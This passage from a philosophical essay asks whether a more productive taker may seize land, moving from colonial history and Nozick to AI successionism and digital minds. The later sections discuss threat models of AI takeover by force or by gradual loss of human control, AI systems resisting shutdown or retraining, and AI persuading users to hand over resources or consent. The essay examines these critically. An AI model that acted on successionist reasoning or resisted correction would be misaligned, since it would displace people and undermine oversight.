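This is correct as a point about reliability. Nobody should take the holders' word that they have nothing to spare, or the settlers' word that the holders do. A rule that always let holders decide would also harm people, such as famine refugees whom a rich country turned away. English enclosure shows the same difficulty, because the landowners who petitioned for an Act and the commoners who opposed it all had a stake in the outcome.

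The symmetry is weaker on standing, but it does not disappear. A settler who acts on his verdict puts the holders off their land, while holders who act on theirs go on living as they did. But the holders also tell everyone else to keep out, and on Kant's account that too is a claim to bind others, which no one can make good alone. If neither side has authority over the other, neither verdict settles who should have the land in the end. In the meantime, there are good reasons to leave the holders where they are. They have built their lives around the place, and a wrongful refusal is usually easier to put right later than a wrongful taking. In Connecticut, the longer the settlers stayed, the stronger Smith's plea for leaving them alone became.

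That last fact is a problem for any rule that favours possession. By 1743 the settlers possessed the land, some of them for seventy years, and the Mohegans wanted to change that. A presumption in favour of whoever is on the land will protect someone who succeeded in taking it, unless judges also consider how he got there. Connecticut's own law supported such an inquiry, since it set no time limit on suits to recover land reserved for Indians. Bollan reminded the judges of this law, without success.

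A presumption is also weaker than a right to refuse forever. Suppose newcomers are in serious need and offer to submit to a court whose members both sides would choose, but the holders reject every court because they might lose. The holders are then insisting on being the sole judges of their own cause, which is what they accused the settlers of doing. That still would not entitle the newcomers to appoint themselves judge, except perhaps in the kind of extreme necessity Grotius described.

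If the holders did accept such a court, and it fairly found that the newcomers would use an upland better, none of the three objections would apply to its ruling. The judges would be reliable, the takers would not have picked them, and both peoples would have given them authority. Holders who still felt wronged would have to argue either that they never agreed to let better use decide the case or that no court should award land on that ground.

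## If the taker really were more productive and impartial

Critics of colonialism can usually point to a false report or a biased judge, so they seldom have to say what they would think if the report were true and the judge fair. They would have to in an imaginary case where a people draws 100 units of benefit a year from its valley and a taker would draw 300. The units measure whatever both peoples agree is good about land, including food, health and free time, so nobody can complain that the taker chose the standard. The holders want to stay. The taker wants only the valley and would leave their council alone.

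### Five stages

At the first stage, the gain is real, the taker keeps all of it, and the holders leave with nothing. Each later stage adds one improvement and keeps the earlier ones. At stage two, the taker gives half the yield to outsiders. At stage three, a court whose judges both peoples helped choose confirms the figures. The holders have agreed to let this court settle the facts, but not award the land. At stage four, the taker pays the holders 100 units a year, which by their own account leaves them exactly as well off as before. At stage five, he goes ahead only if they agree, and they settle on 125.

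| Stage | Taker | Outsiders | Holders | Who stops objecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The gain is real | 300 | 0 | 0 | Critics who disputed only the facts |
| 2. Sharing with outsiders | 150 | 150 | 0 | Some who judge by results, if the outsiders are desperate |
| 3. A neutral judge | 150 | 150 | 0 | Critics who objected only to a biased standard or judge |
| 4. Full compensation | 50 | 150 | 100 | Most who judge by results, and critics of underpayment |
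| 5. Consent | 25 | 150 | 125 | Those who defend the holders' title or their equal say |

The valley yields 300 units at every stage, so someone who cares only about output would not object even at stage one. A strict Lockean may not object either, if the holders only hunted there and the taker leaves enough for others. But the Lockean would also let a settler who got only 50 units plough the same unowned ground, so the taker's higher yield is not the Lockean's reason.

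Sharing with outsiders matters most to people who judge a taking by its results. Weltman would let newcomers in if and only if that "would lead to more justice". If the outsiders are starving and the holders can live elsewhere, he might accept the taking at stage two, though he could still ask why the taker keeps 150 while the people who lost the valley get nothing. Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) explains why sharing will not persuade others. A person may suffer at the dentist now to benefit later, but a society is not a single person, so a holder who loses her valley to feed strangers gets nothing in return.

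The court at stage three satisfies critics who objected only that the judge had a stake in the outcome. It does not fully answer the objection about standing, because the holders never authorized anyone to award the valley. Giving that authorization would have come close to consent.

At stage four, the holders lose nothing they can measure, and the outsiders gain. Weltman has no obvious reason to object, and neither does someone who thinks English enclosure was wrong only because it underpaid the commoners. The taker also may not be making the nonautonomy assumption that Agrawal and Buchanan condemn, since the taker can think the holders competent and still prefer 300 to 100.

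Nozick gives two reasons why full compensation is not enough. One is that it gives the taker the whole benefit of the exchange. The holders would accept anything above 100, and the taker would pay more if he had to, but if he pays exactly 100, they get none of the gain from their own land. Nozick sees no reason why one side should always get all of it. A fairer payment would be the price the two sides would have agreed on, but the best way to find that price is to let them negotiate.

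Nozick's other reason is fear. A man may think $2,000 is fair compensation for a broken arm. But if a stranger says he may break the man's arm next month and will pay $2,000 if he does, the man will spend the month afraid. Nozick adds that people would not feel this way about losing a car if they knew they would be fully compensated. Losing a homeland seems more like having an arm broken than like losing a car. Paying the holders also does nothing for neighbouring peoples who now wonder whether they are next.

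A generous taker could meet much of this. He could pay the holders 200, and the rule could apply so rarely that nobody else worried about it. Nozick's point about the dentist does not apply here, because the taker is no longer sacrificing the holders for anyone else. The remaining objection is that the holders said no. Nozick acknowledges that ruling out force used for its victim's own benefit would take further steps, which he says must start from the fact that each person has a life of her own to lead. Ypi takes a similar step for peoples when she compares colonial rule to a forced marriage.

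Vitoria, Kant, Ypi, and Ferguson and Veneziani would all still require consent, with the exceptions each allows. Even if the valley gave its holders more than a fair share of the world's resources, Ferguson and Veneziani could ask them for compensation instead of the land.

Holders who agree to sell their land have not thereby agreed to foreign rule. If the taker also wanted to govern them, Ypi and Renzo would object even to a benign government if the holders had not accepted it. Vitoria's guardianship, which had to benefit the people ruled, would not apply to holders who can govern themselves.

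### Why not buy the valley?

The economist Miles Kimball argues in Supply Side Liberal's *John Locke Off Base with His Assumption* (2017) that takers with much better technology should be able to pay for the land. At a minimum, he would make rich outsiders buy it, as settlers in New Zealand often did from the Māori. Taking land because new technology lets people live on less of it would require a rule that reopens old claims whenever technology improves, which he calls "a recipe for a big mess". In the valley, a second taker who could draw 400 units would have the same case against the first, who would have to give way if he were impartial.

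If the taker keeps the whole yield, any yearly price between 100 and 300 leaves both sides better off. A taker who uses force therefore has to explain why he didn't pay. He may be less productive than he claims, or he may be able to pay and prefer not to.

American history offers some evidence for the second explanation. Anderson and McChesney's *Raid or Trade?* (1994) models the choice between fighting for land and negotiating for it. As The American Conservative summarizes it, the choice depended on the relative cost of each, so better weapons made violence more likely, while clear tribal land rights made bargaining more likely. Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* reports that the United States signed far more treaties with Indians than it fought battles against them in each decade from 1790 to 1840, but that battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades. Settlers who wanted land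 once had to fight for it themselves or rely on local militias, but the Mexican War of the 1840s left the country with a standing army.

The timing fits the theory but does not prove it, since settlers were also moving west among different peoples and wanted more land. Still, American farmers did not suddenly become too poor to buy land in the 1840s. If Anderson and McChesney are right, the change came because fighting became less of a burden, and that has nothing to do with who would use the land better.

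#### Bargaining under threat

A count of treaties also exaggerates how much free exchange there was. Suppose the taker could seize the valley at a cost equivalent to 60 units a year. He will not pay more than 60 for it, because fighting would then be cheaper. The holders would have refused anything below 100, but they may now sign for 30 because they could otherwise lose the valley for nothing. Both sides prefer the treaty to a war, but the holders are far worse off than if the taker had stayed away.

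Wood (1992), in *The elasticity of force*, concludes that the American government used its military strength to lower the prices it paid for Indian land. *Settler colonialism coercion and activism* (2020) uses game theory to argue that settlers acted strategically before an exchange to undermine the other side's consent. The purchase argument therefore works only if the holders can refuse to sell and keep the valley, a condition Kimball does not spell out. If they can, even a very rich buyer has to offer them more than the valley is worth to them.

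#### Holdouts

A defender of force can reply that voluntary sales sometimes fail even if everyone would gain. Suppose ten bands share the valley, each drawing 10 units, and the taker needs all of it for a reservoir. Nine bands sell for 15 units each, or 135 in all. The tenth can then demand almost all of the remaining 165. If every band waits to be last, nobody sells, and they all miss a deal they would have welcomed.

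Governments use compulsory purchase partly for this reason, which is a good one in the right conditions. But most settlers wanted farms, and a farmer can plough one field without owning the next. Where a people holds its land in common, there is a single seller, and the bands can settle among themselves what to do about a stubborn member. A single seller can still ask too much and lose the sale, but buyers run that risk in any market, and it does not usually entitle them to take what they failed to buy.

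An outsider also cannot tell a band that is holding out for a better offer from one that does not want to leave. A taker who may overrule holdouts will therefore be tempted to treat every refusal as holding out.

#### Land that is not for sale

Some holders would refuse any price for at least part of the valley, such as the hill where they bury their dead. Full compensation is then impossible, and stage four cannot be reached. Nozick points out that a rule that allows harms only if the victim is compensated would in effect forbid harms that nobody can compensate.

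If the holders refuse 299 because they really do prefer the valley to almost everything the taker could get from it, the original figure of 100 probably left out something that matters to them. But prices are an imperfect measure of value, so neither a sale nor a refusal proves whose use is better. A rich people can turn down an offer that a hungry one has to accept, so a sale does not prove that the sellers cared less about the land. Holders may also refuse by mistake, for example because they wrongly doubt that the taker will pay. None of this gives the taker a right to the valley.

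### Productivity and need

The taker so far has been rich enough to do without the valley. Suppose the takers were instead famine refugees who farm badly. They would get only 80 units from land that gives the holders 100, but they would die without somewhere to plant. The better-use argument favours the rich improver and gives the refugees nothing. Most people would judge the other way round, which suggests that better-use arguments often appeal because the people behind them are in need.

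Weltman writes that it would be unjust for someone to starve because others want to sell surplus potatoes to pay for a fifth yacht. The starving man's complaint would be just as good if the potato growers were the best farmers in the world. Weltman's case for the famine settlers in Colorado is also more persuasive because the Coloradans have "plenty of land". If the holders of the valley needed all 100 units to stay alive, the refugees' case would be much weaker, as it would be under Grotius's rule that nobody may take from an owner in equal need.

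Need also justifies less than productivity would. The refugees' claim ends with the emergency, and they have no claim to this field if the holders offer them food or another field. An improver's claim has no such limit, because he can always say that he would use the next field better too.

In *Imperialism, A Study* (1902), the English economist J. A. Hobson shows how easily one claim turns into the other. He asks whether a country with plenty of unused land may refuse to let in people who have lost theirs to famine or flood, and answers that their right of self-preservation comes before all others. He then observes that the imperialists of his day had stretched this plea by calling Europe's dependence on tropical sugar, tea, coffee and rubber a need. But an Englishman can survive without rubber, and he can usually buy it.

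Hobson thought forcible interference with another people could be legitimate on three conditions. It must serve the civilization of the world rather than the special interest of the interfering nation, it must improve the lives of the people subjected to it, and an organized body representing "civilised humanity", not the interfering nation, must judge whether it does both. These conditions resemble stages two to four, and none of them requires consent. Tan argues in *Hobson on White Parasitism and Its Solutions* that Hobson ranked humanity in a hierarchy of racial "souls", which may help explain why he did not require consent.

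Yet Hobson doubted that even a permanent international council would judge fairly. Its members might mistake a people's slow growth for incapacity, or become a "self-chosen oligarchy" that lived off those it claimed to civilize. His own example of good imperial rule was Basutoland, now Lesotho, which kept out the Europeans who would have developed it. Britain left most government to the chiefs, Europeans could not own land, and nobody worked the mines.

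### A taker who always gains more

In the valley, the taker's advantage is three to one. If he has the same advantage in the next valley, the better-use argument justifies taking that one too, and so on until he has them all. Real farmers run short of labour and attention, so each new valley would eventually add less. But anyone who relies on this limit to stop the taking has conceded that a taker who never ran short could have everything.

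Nozick imagined *utility monsters*, who gain enormously more from any sacrifice than the people who make it lose. He used them to argue against utilitarianism, the view that people should bring about the greatest total happiness. Utilitarianism seems to require everyone to sacrifice themselves to the monsters, which he considered unacceptable.

A pure better-use principle faces the same objection and has fewer defences. A utilitarian can reject stage one on the grounds that another 300 units mean little to a rich taker, whereas losing 100 ruins the holders. The better-use principle counts only what the land produces, so a taker who let the harvest rot in a warehouse might still qualify.

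*Group prioritarianism* (Hong 2024) tests several other theories of value with a numerical version of the monster. Hong imagines that the resources for one happy human life could instead support ten beings, each with 100 times the human's well-being. He has future AI systems in mind, but the arithmetic would be the same for any beings. Replacing one human with ten of them raises both total and average well-being. Repeating the step would eventually leave no humans, although each replacement would have made the world better by both measures.

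Replacement can still come out better when extra weight is given to the worst off. On one common version of that view, each life counts for the square root of its well-being. A being with 100 times a human's well-being then counts ten times as much as the human, and ten such beings count 100 times as much. This reduces their advantage from a thousandfold to a hundredfold but does not remove it. Theories on which a world can be better only if it is better for some particular person do resist replacement, but they leave a great many worlds impossible to rank.

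Hong proposes giving weight to the welfare of groups as well as individuals. He compares a nature preserve that gives 100 polar bears 5 units of well-being each with a shopping mall that gives 1,000 humans 1 unit each. The mall produces twice as much well-being but would wipe out the bears, and many people would choose the preserve. His idea could keep a small people in the valley from losing everything to a more productive one. But they would keep a share because their group would otherwise do badly, not because the valley is theirs, and the theory's weights would determine how much they kept.

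Hong also compares possible populations, some of which would not contain the same individuals. But the valley's holders already exist and live there. Someone could accept that a world full of his imagined beings would be better and still deny that anyone may clear people from a valley to make room for them.

### How far to trust judgments about such a case

Unlike the taker in stage four, real colonizers exaggerated their yields, judged their own claims and seldom paid in full. A reader who still dislikes the taking in stage four may therefore not fully believe that this taker is different. She may suspect, for example, that the payments will stop after ten years. That suspicion would be sensible about any actual taker, but stage four rules it out, so a judgment that depends on it is about a different case.

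Renzo thinks the belief in a distinctive colonial wrong is so widely shared that philosophers should be reluctant to give it up, and he notes that even Valentini, who rejects it, grants that it is plausible. But widespread agreement about real colonies gives the belief little support, because people who think conquest is wrong only when it is brutal will condemn Cortés along with those who think it is always wrong.

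Nozick noticed a more general version of this difficulty. One theory might forbid anyone to sacrifice a human being for others, while another might forbid human beings to do so but allow some higher being to do it. People have never dealt with such a being, so the two theories have the same implications for almost everything that has happened, and we cannot tell from ordinary moral experience which is right.

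More familiar cases help a little because they are easier to believe. A gardener who could grow more on her neighbour's plot may not take it, even if she leaves full payment on the doorstep, yet many people would let a government force the sale of a house for a railway. The difference seems to lie in public need and a shared legal order, since the gardener's greater productivity did not entitle her to the plot. These comparisons support requiring the holders' consent when the taker offers only a larger yield. They cannot settle the matter, because someone who sees a conflict between the two cases could resolve it by rejecting the forced sale or by allowing the gardener to take the plot. Nozick makes the general point that arguments from similar cases can expose an inconsistency without showing which judgment to change.

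Nozick also imagines visitors from another planet who pass through all the human stages of moral development and then, they say, fourteen more. They report that the higher stages let them see that they may sacrifice humans for their own well-being, but they cannot explain why because humans are too primitive to follow the reasoning. People who know they are fallible cannot rule out that the visitors are right. But Nozick adds that a long series of stages can end in decline, as a human life may end in senility. The holders of the valley would face the same problem with a taker whose judgment was supposed to be better than theirs. They could check his harvest figures, but if they could not follow his reasons for thinking the figures entitled him to the valley, they would have only his word for it.

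## What the dispute implies for AI

So far, no real taker has gotten more from the land by the holders' own standards. An AI system might be the first. Humans could not then defend their hold on the Earth with evidence that they had used the land, like the evidence archaeologists found at Sixty Islands, because the AI could accept that evidence and still be right that it would get more from the same land and energy.

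An AI system might make more of a resource than people do in two ways. It might produce more for others, as settlers said they would by growing wheat, or it might get more well-being out of what it consumes, if it can have well-being at all. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) explore the second possibility in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, where they imagine machine minds whose experiences and desires matter morally. Such minds could run thousands of times faster than a brain, fitting thousands of years of experience into one calendar year. They might never grow bored with a pleasure, and they could copy themselves in moments. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could keep ten digital minds alive for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. Shulman and Bostrom use the term *super-beneficiary* for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being,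 which Nozick called a utility monster.

"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" makes a case that is harder to dismiss than Locke's, which depended on English prices. It argues that digital minds could have more well-being than humans, whether well-being consists in pleasure, satisfied desires or goods such as friendship and achievement. Some of the examples are weak. A mind that wanted only to have a certain red button pressed once would be very easy to satisfy, but few people would give up a valley for it. The argument doesn't need that example, because it has to succeed on only one of these accounts of well-being. But it cannot show that humans would be better off for giving way. Growing wheat was a better use of a hungry people's valley only if they got to eat the wheat, and here the benefit would go to the digital minds.

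### The successionists

AI successionists hold that AI systems may or should replace humans in shaping or inhabiting the future. In September 2025 a group of them met at the New York Academy of Sciences to discuss building a "Worthy Successor". According to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), the organizer, Dan Faggella, compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that now carries it. He suggested that if AI could carry the flame much further, and feel kinds of bliss that humans cannot imagine, perhaps we should let it. A researcher from a major AI company said it would be all right if no humans survived, because the human spirit would live on in AI systems, which had learned from human text.

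This is the better-use argument with bliss, rather than wheat, as the better use. Other successionists argue more from inevitability. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes the computer scientist Richard Sutton as calling succession inevitable and saying that "we should not resist" it, though AI may "displace us from existence". But even if one side is certain to win, that does not give it a right to anything. Chief Justice Marshall at least admitted that he was enforcing a conquest without judging whether it was just.

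Vox answers the successionists by asking "more valuable to whom?" and argues that value is always value to someone. This is a good reply to anyone who argues on behalf of the cosmos, because the cosmos cannot benefit from how its resources are used. It does not answer Shulman and Bostrom, because the digital minds they describe would themselves benefit.

Jan Kulveit, in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, asks why successionism spreads. Many people who build AI know the arguments that it could end in catastrophe, but they also want to think well of themselves. Believing that replacing humanity is noble removes the discomfort. This explanation resembles the complaint that settlers were poor judges of whether Indians needed their hunting grounds, and it has the same limit, since a convenient belief can be true. One reader replied that somebody could write much the same essay about people who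 fear AI. Kulveit thinks successionism is false, but he puts most of his arguments for that in an appendix.

### Force, agreement and gradual loss

Humans could lose control of the future in several ways, and the positions in the colonial dispute imply different judgments of them. Those positions concern dealings between human beings. The table extends their reasoning to AI systems, assuming that such systems can have rights and interests.

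| Position | AI takes control by force | Humans hand it over | Humans lose it gradually but keep their property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title comes from use or a clear claim (Ferguson and Veneziani) | Theft, because humans were here first | Valid for what each person owns | No wrong unless AI systems hold more than a fair share |
| Ownership does not depend on ability (Vitoria) | Theft, however able the taker | Valid if people understand it and nobody threatens them | No wrong, unless a guardian then rules humans for its own profit |
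| Good ends do not license force (Kant) | Wrong, whatever the benefits | Valid by honest contract | Each trade is rightful, but humans must remain fellow lawmakers |
| Foreign rule is domination (Ypi, Stilz, Renzo) | Wrong, even if AI governs well | Needs real consent and fair terms afterwards | Wrong once humans have lost their say |
| Only the results count (Weltman) | Permissible if it makes the world more just | The same | The same |

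The table omits critics whose only complaint was that the colonizers got their facts wrong, because such critics would have no objection to a well-informed AI that made the same argument. Defenders of title can still object that humans already own the Earth, so the taker's efficiency is irrelevant.

#### Taking by force

Scott Alexander (2024), in *Should The Future Be Human?*, imagines that scientists detect an alien fleet on its way to kill everyone and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than humans and presumably conscious, with hopes of their own. He thinks even Larry Page, the Google co-founder who once called Elon Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to digital life, would want humanity to win. Alexander asks whether it was racist not to want English colonists to wipe out Native Americans, and says that would be a very strange use of the word. He thinks the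 basic rights to life, liberty and property are enough to decide the question.

Alexander's verdict is surely right, but his example doesn't show why, because killing everyone would be wrong under every theory in the table, including Weltman's unless the gains were colossal. A harder case is a fleet that moves people to comfortable new homes and pays for everything it takes. Alexander's appeal to liberty and property would still condemn this, but a critic who objected only to the killing would have to allow it. Alexander also remarks that aliens who want to kill humanity are "not as superior to us as they think". That may be true, but it makes the objection depend on the aliens' moral failings, which suggests that a truly superior fleet might be entitled to the planet. Vitoria's answer is safer because he grants the superiority and denies that it matters.

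In *Eigenism*, Hendrycks (2026) imagines that the mayor of Chicago could sell the city's parks and buy a supercomputer for a new AI that turns electricity into bliss thousands of times more intense than any human feels. Someone who counts only total well-being may have to approve the sale. Hendrycks thinks it would betray the city, and he explains why with a formula that multiplies each being's well-being by its *connectedness* to the community, a number between 0 and 1, and adds up the results. Connectedness measures how much of the community's particular history, relationships and projects that being carries. The new AI carries none of Chicago's, so its connectedness is 0 and its bliss doesn't count in the mayor's decision.

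The formula gives that result only if the machine's connectedness is zero. If it were one thousandth, bliss worth ten thousand times what the parks give Chicagoans would still justify the sale. Connectedness would also have been a poor guide in Massachusetts, where John Winthrop could have used it to count Indians for less than Englishmen. Hendrycks says that a low score is never a licence to ignore anyone, but colonized people usually got low scores. His theory explains why Chicagoans should keep their parks, but not how a taker with no ties to Chicago would wrong them by seizing the land. A theory of title can explain that wrong, because it gives Chicagoans a claim that holds against strangers.

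#### Handing over

Alexander writes that he would be most willing to accept replacement by AI if it happened without force. Nearly every position in the table allows a voluntary transfer, so the difficulty is deciding who could make one.

Kulveit observes that most people want their children to inherit the future, and he concludes that the main routes to AI succession are force and trickery. A company that released a system meant to replace humanity would be giving away something it did not own. Vitoria made the same argument about Pope Alexander VI, who did not own the Indian provinces he granted to Spain. A majority vote would be a better justification, but the English landowners who outvoted their neighbours also had a majority, at least by the value of their land. Those neighbours lost rights such as cutting gorse, and people who want to go on living in a human society would lose much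 more.

The consent would also have to be informed, as Kant required of contracts for land. Kulveit points out that some versions of ChatGPT have already persuaded users to give them resources and to campaign for AI rights, and he expects later systems to be far more persuasive. Consent obtained that way might be worth little more than a mark on a treaty the signer could not read. He accepts that a much wiser humanity might one day choose some kind of handover after long reflection, but he distinguishes that from one that happens because nobody stops it.

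Alexander also argues that people alive today have no right to choose extinction on behalf of all the humans who might otherwise exist. But in one of his happier stories, humans may die out because robots are more fun than real relationships. Nobody in that story is driven out, and people who are never born hold no land. The argument could also favor succession, because if possible people have a claim to exist, possible digital minds may have one too, and there could be far more of them. The claims of people already alive are a stronger basis for opposing succession.

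#### Losing control by degrees

In *Being nicer than Clippy*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the clearest case of a loss without theft. He imagines a sect of humans whose main wish is to make paperclips. They are kind, law-abiding, and cleverer and better organized than everyone else. Their honest trading makes the whole society richer, but it also gives them a growing share of its capital and influence. Eventually they can decide what happens to most of the resources of the future, and they turn those resources into paperclips. Everyone else keeps a secure and generous plot.

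Carlsmith would regard that as a catastrophic waste. But he insists that it differs from being killed or robbed and does not justify the same resistance. A liberal society lets people use what is theirs in ways their neighbours find pointless, such as collecting stamps or listening to noise music. This is also the right answer when humans make a better-use argument. If peaceful AI systems had fairly acquired a valley and filled it with paperclips, our preference for joy and beauty would not entitle us to take it.

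Secure property rights protect only people who own property. Shulman and Bostrom warn that if digital minds multiply until their wages barely cover the cost of running them, human wages could fall below what a human needs to live. People who owned shares might do very well, but those who lived by working would be in the position of English labourers after enclosure, who lost their living without losing anything a commissioner would recognize as their property. This problem is absent from the paperclip story only because everyone in it is assumed to have a large backyard.

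Giving each digital mind a vote raises a further problem, because a population that can copy itself will soon control taxes and property law. Ypi's demand for equal terms seems to require those votes, just as it let a large group of newcomers outvote a hunting people in their common assembly. Stilz better explains what would be wrong, since humans in a mostly digital electorate would be like the annexed Libyans in her example, who had equal votes but still lost their say in how they were governed. Shulman and Bostrom propose that anyone who creates copies should share a single vote with them, a rule they think we would accept for humans who could clone themselves.

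It is also unclear whether property rights would last. Salib and Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) that humans and AI systems with conflicting goals are in a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side does best by striking first although both would gain from peace. Under present law, companies own AI systems and can switch them off or retrain them, so a system with conflicting goals has little to lose by resisting. Salib and Goldstein would let AI systems own property, make contracts and sue for damages. Both sides would then gain from trade, and a war would destroy those gains.

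Salib and Goldstein's simplest example has two equally strong sides and a war that would destroy 20 per cent of all resources. Each side can expect 40 per cent from fighting, so both should prefer any peaceful division that gives them more. If the AI side instead had a 90 per cent chance of winning, it could expect 72 per cent from war and humans only 8, so humans might rationally accept a peace that left them with 9. The holders of the valley faced the same kind of bargain when the taker could seize it with little loss. Salib and Goldstein concede that an arbitrarily powerful AI would have no reason to trade, although they think a system could become very powerful before it reached that point. Their proposal gives a strong party a valuable reason to keep the peace, but it doesn't ensure that the terms will be fair.

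### Where the comparison breaks down

Unlike settlers, AI systems may have no interests. On Vitoria's test, which gives rights only to beings that can suffer a wrong, a machine that feels and wants nothing could not own land. Carlsmith is less sure that consciousness is the right test. He worries that aliens with a different theory of mind might decide that humans lack whatever the aliens consider essential. He would give some weight to whether a system has preferences and can cooperate.

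If AI systems do lack interests, their owners could still make the better-use argument. A company could say that its machines would get more from a town's land and water than the townspeople do, and that the public would benefit. Humans would then be displacing other humans, as at Barton-upon-Humber, and the objections to the colonial argument would apply unchanged.

Humans also have a choice the Mohegans never had, because humans, or a few of them, would be creating the AI systems. The English settlers came by what Kant called "merely our own will". Shulman and Bostrom separate whether to create super-beneficiaries from how to treat them once they exist. A person who thinks morality requires making people happy, but not creating more happy people, has no duty to create them, and may have a duty not to if their claims would ruin everyone else. Once they exist, that reasoning no longer applies,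 and refusing them everything would be hard to defend.

It also matters that only a few people would build digital minds. If a company created a million needy minds, it seems unfair that a fisherman in Peru should have to make room for them. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that people able to produce children every few minutes might first have to post a bond to cover their upkeep. The same rule could apply to digital minds, so that those who chose to create them would pay for them. But humanity as a whole may get no gratitude for creating AI systems. Van Belle (2026), in *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, guesses at the principles a sentient superintelligence might hold, and has little confidence that they would include special care for its makers. Successionists such as the roboticist Hans Moravec call AI systems our "mind children". Even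 if they were, that would not normally entitle them to displace us.

#### Empty space

Most of the resources in dispute may lie far from Earth. Carlsmith cites an estimate of about twenty billion reachable galaxies, and he denies that they are "ours" in any meaningful sense. He compares a contest over them to two countries racing to settle uninhabited territory. In a footnote, he asks, "Like the colonialists?", and answers that the word "uninhabited" is really important.

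Colonizers said that America was open to whoever would use it, and they were wrong because people lived there. The same claim might be true of a distant galaxy if nobody lives in it. Vitoria held that deserted regions belong to the first occupant, and Locke designed his labour theory for land that nobody owned. An AI system that settled such a place would not need a better-use argument, because it would displace no one. The main restraint would be Locke's proviso that enough and as good be left for others, since whoever sent out the first ships might claim everything.

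But the proviso is hard to apply to beings that can copy themselves. If every mind were entitled to an equal share, eight billion humans and a trillion digital minds would divide the total so that humans together got less than 1 per cent. The human share would then fall by about half each time the digital population doubled. A rule meant to stop anyone from taking too much would reward whoever multiplied fastest, unless it fixed the shares before the copying began.

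Even a tiny share of the resources in space would be enormous. Shulman and Bostrom compare giving everything to humans, giving everything to super-beneficiaries, and giving super-beneficiaries 99.99 per cent and humans 0.01 per cent. Someone who wants only the greatest total well-being should find the split 99.99 per cent as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. An ordinary human might find it at least 90 per cent as good as humans having everything, because digital minds would create so much wealth to share. Both sides therefore have reason to accept the split in advance, while neither knows which will end up stronger.

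That bargain is sensible for unclaimed galaxies but would be much worse for the Earth, where 0.01 per cent of the land is about 15,000 square kilometres, less than the area of Kuwait. The two cases also differ in principle, because nobody holds the galaxies that humans would be agreeing to divide, whereas on the Earth humans would be giving up their homes and could refuse.

### Humans as the colonizers

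Every writer discussed here is human, and so is everyone who will decide in the near future whether AI systems have interests. Humans benefit if the answer is no. The objection that people should not judge their own case therefore applies to the defenders of humanity as well as to successionists at AI companies. Shulman and Bostrom ask anyone who wants to reserve special privileges for humans to consider first whether that position resembles a doctrine of racial supremacy. They add that treating digital minds differently from humans need not be unjust, because the two may be built very differently.

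If AI systems come to have interests, humans might be the ones who resemble colonizers. Companies own the systems and decide what they do and whether they keep running. This arrangement would build in Agrawal and Buchanan's nonautonomy assumption, that the others cannot manage their own affairs. Even Salib and Goldstein, who would let AI systems own property, would deny them rights to privacy, reproduction and self-improvement because they think these rights would endanger humans. Carlsmith considers a thought experiment by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, in which programmers with the power to determine the future give every human a say in it. Carlsmith suggests that the programmers should plausibly also include any AI systems that matter morally and already share the world with us. If having different values were a reason to exclude these systems, it would be a reason to exclude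 many humans too.

The colonial comparison fits AI only partly. AI systems had no country for humans to invade and no self-government to overthrow, so neither Moore's complaint about territory nor Renzo's about a captured community fits them well. Slavery and wardship are closer comparisons. Vitoria's condition that guardians rule for the ward's benefit would be hard to meet here, since companies build AI systems largely to sell the systems' work.

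Humans would also have a power that no colonial government had, because a developer can decide what a digital mind wants before it exists. France, by contrast, offered citizenship to Africans who had learned to think like the French. Shulman and Bostrom consider creating minds that reliably support human property and privileges, and ask whether consent designed in this way has any moral weight. They see two differences between this and engineering a child to be obedient. A programmer has to give the system some preferences, so there is no natural character to leave alone, and a well-designed mind might have no suppressed wishes that conflict with the ones it was given.

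Those points address the worry that the mind would be unhappy. But its agreement is still not evidence that the terms are fair, because the developer could have made it agree to almost any terms. Likewise, if a persuasive AI talked humans into giving up the Earth, their agreement would not be evidence that the terms were fair.
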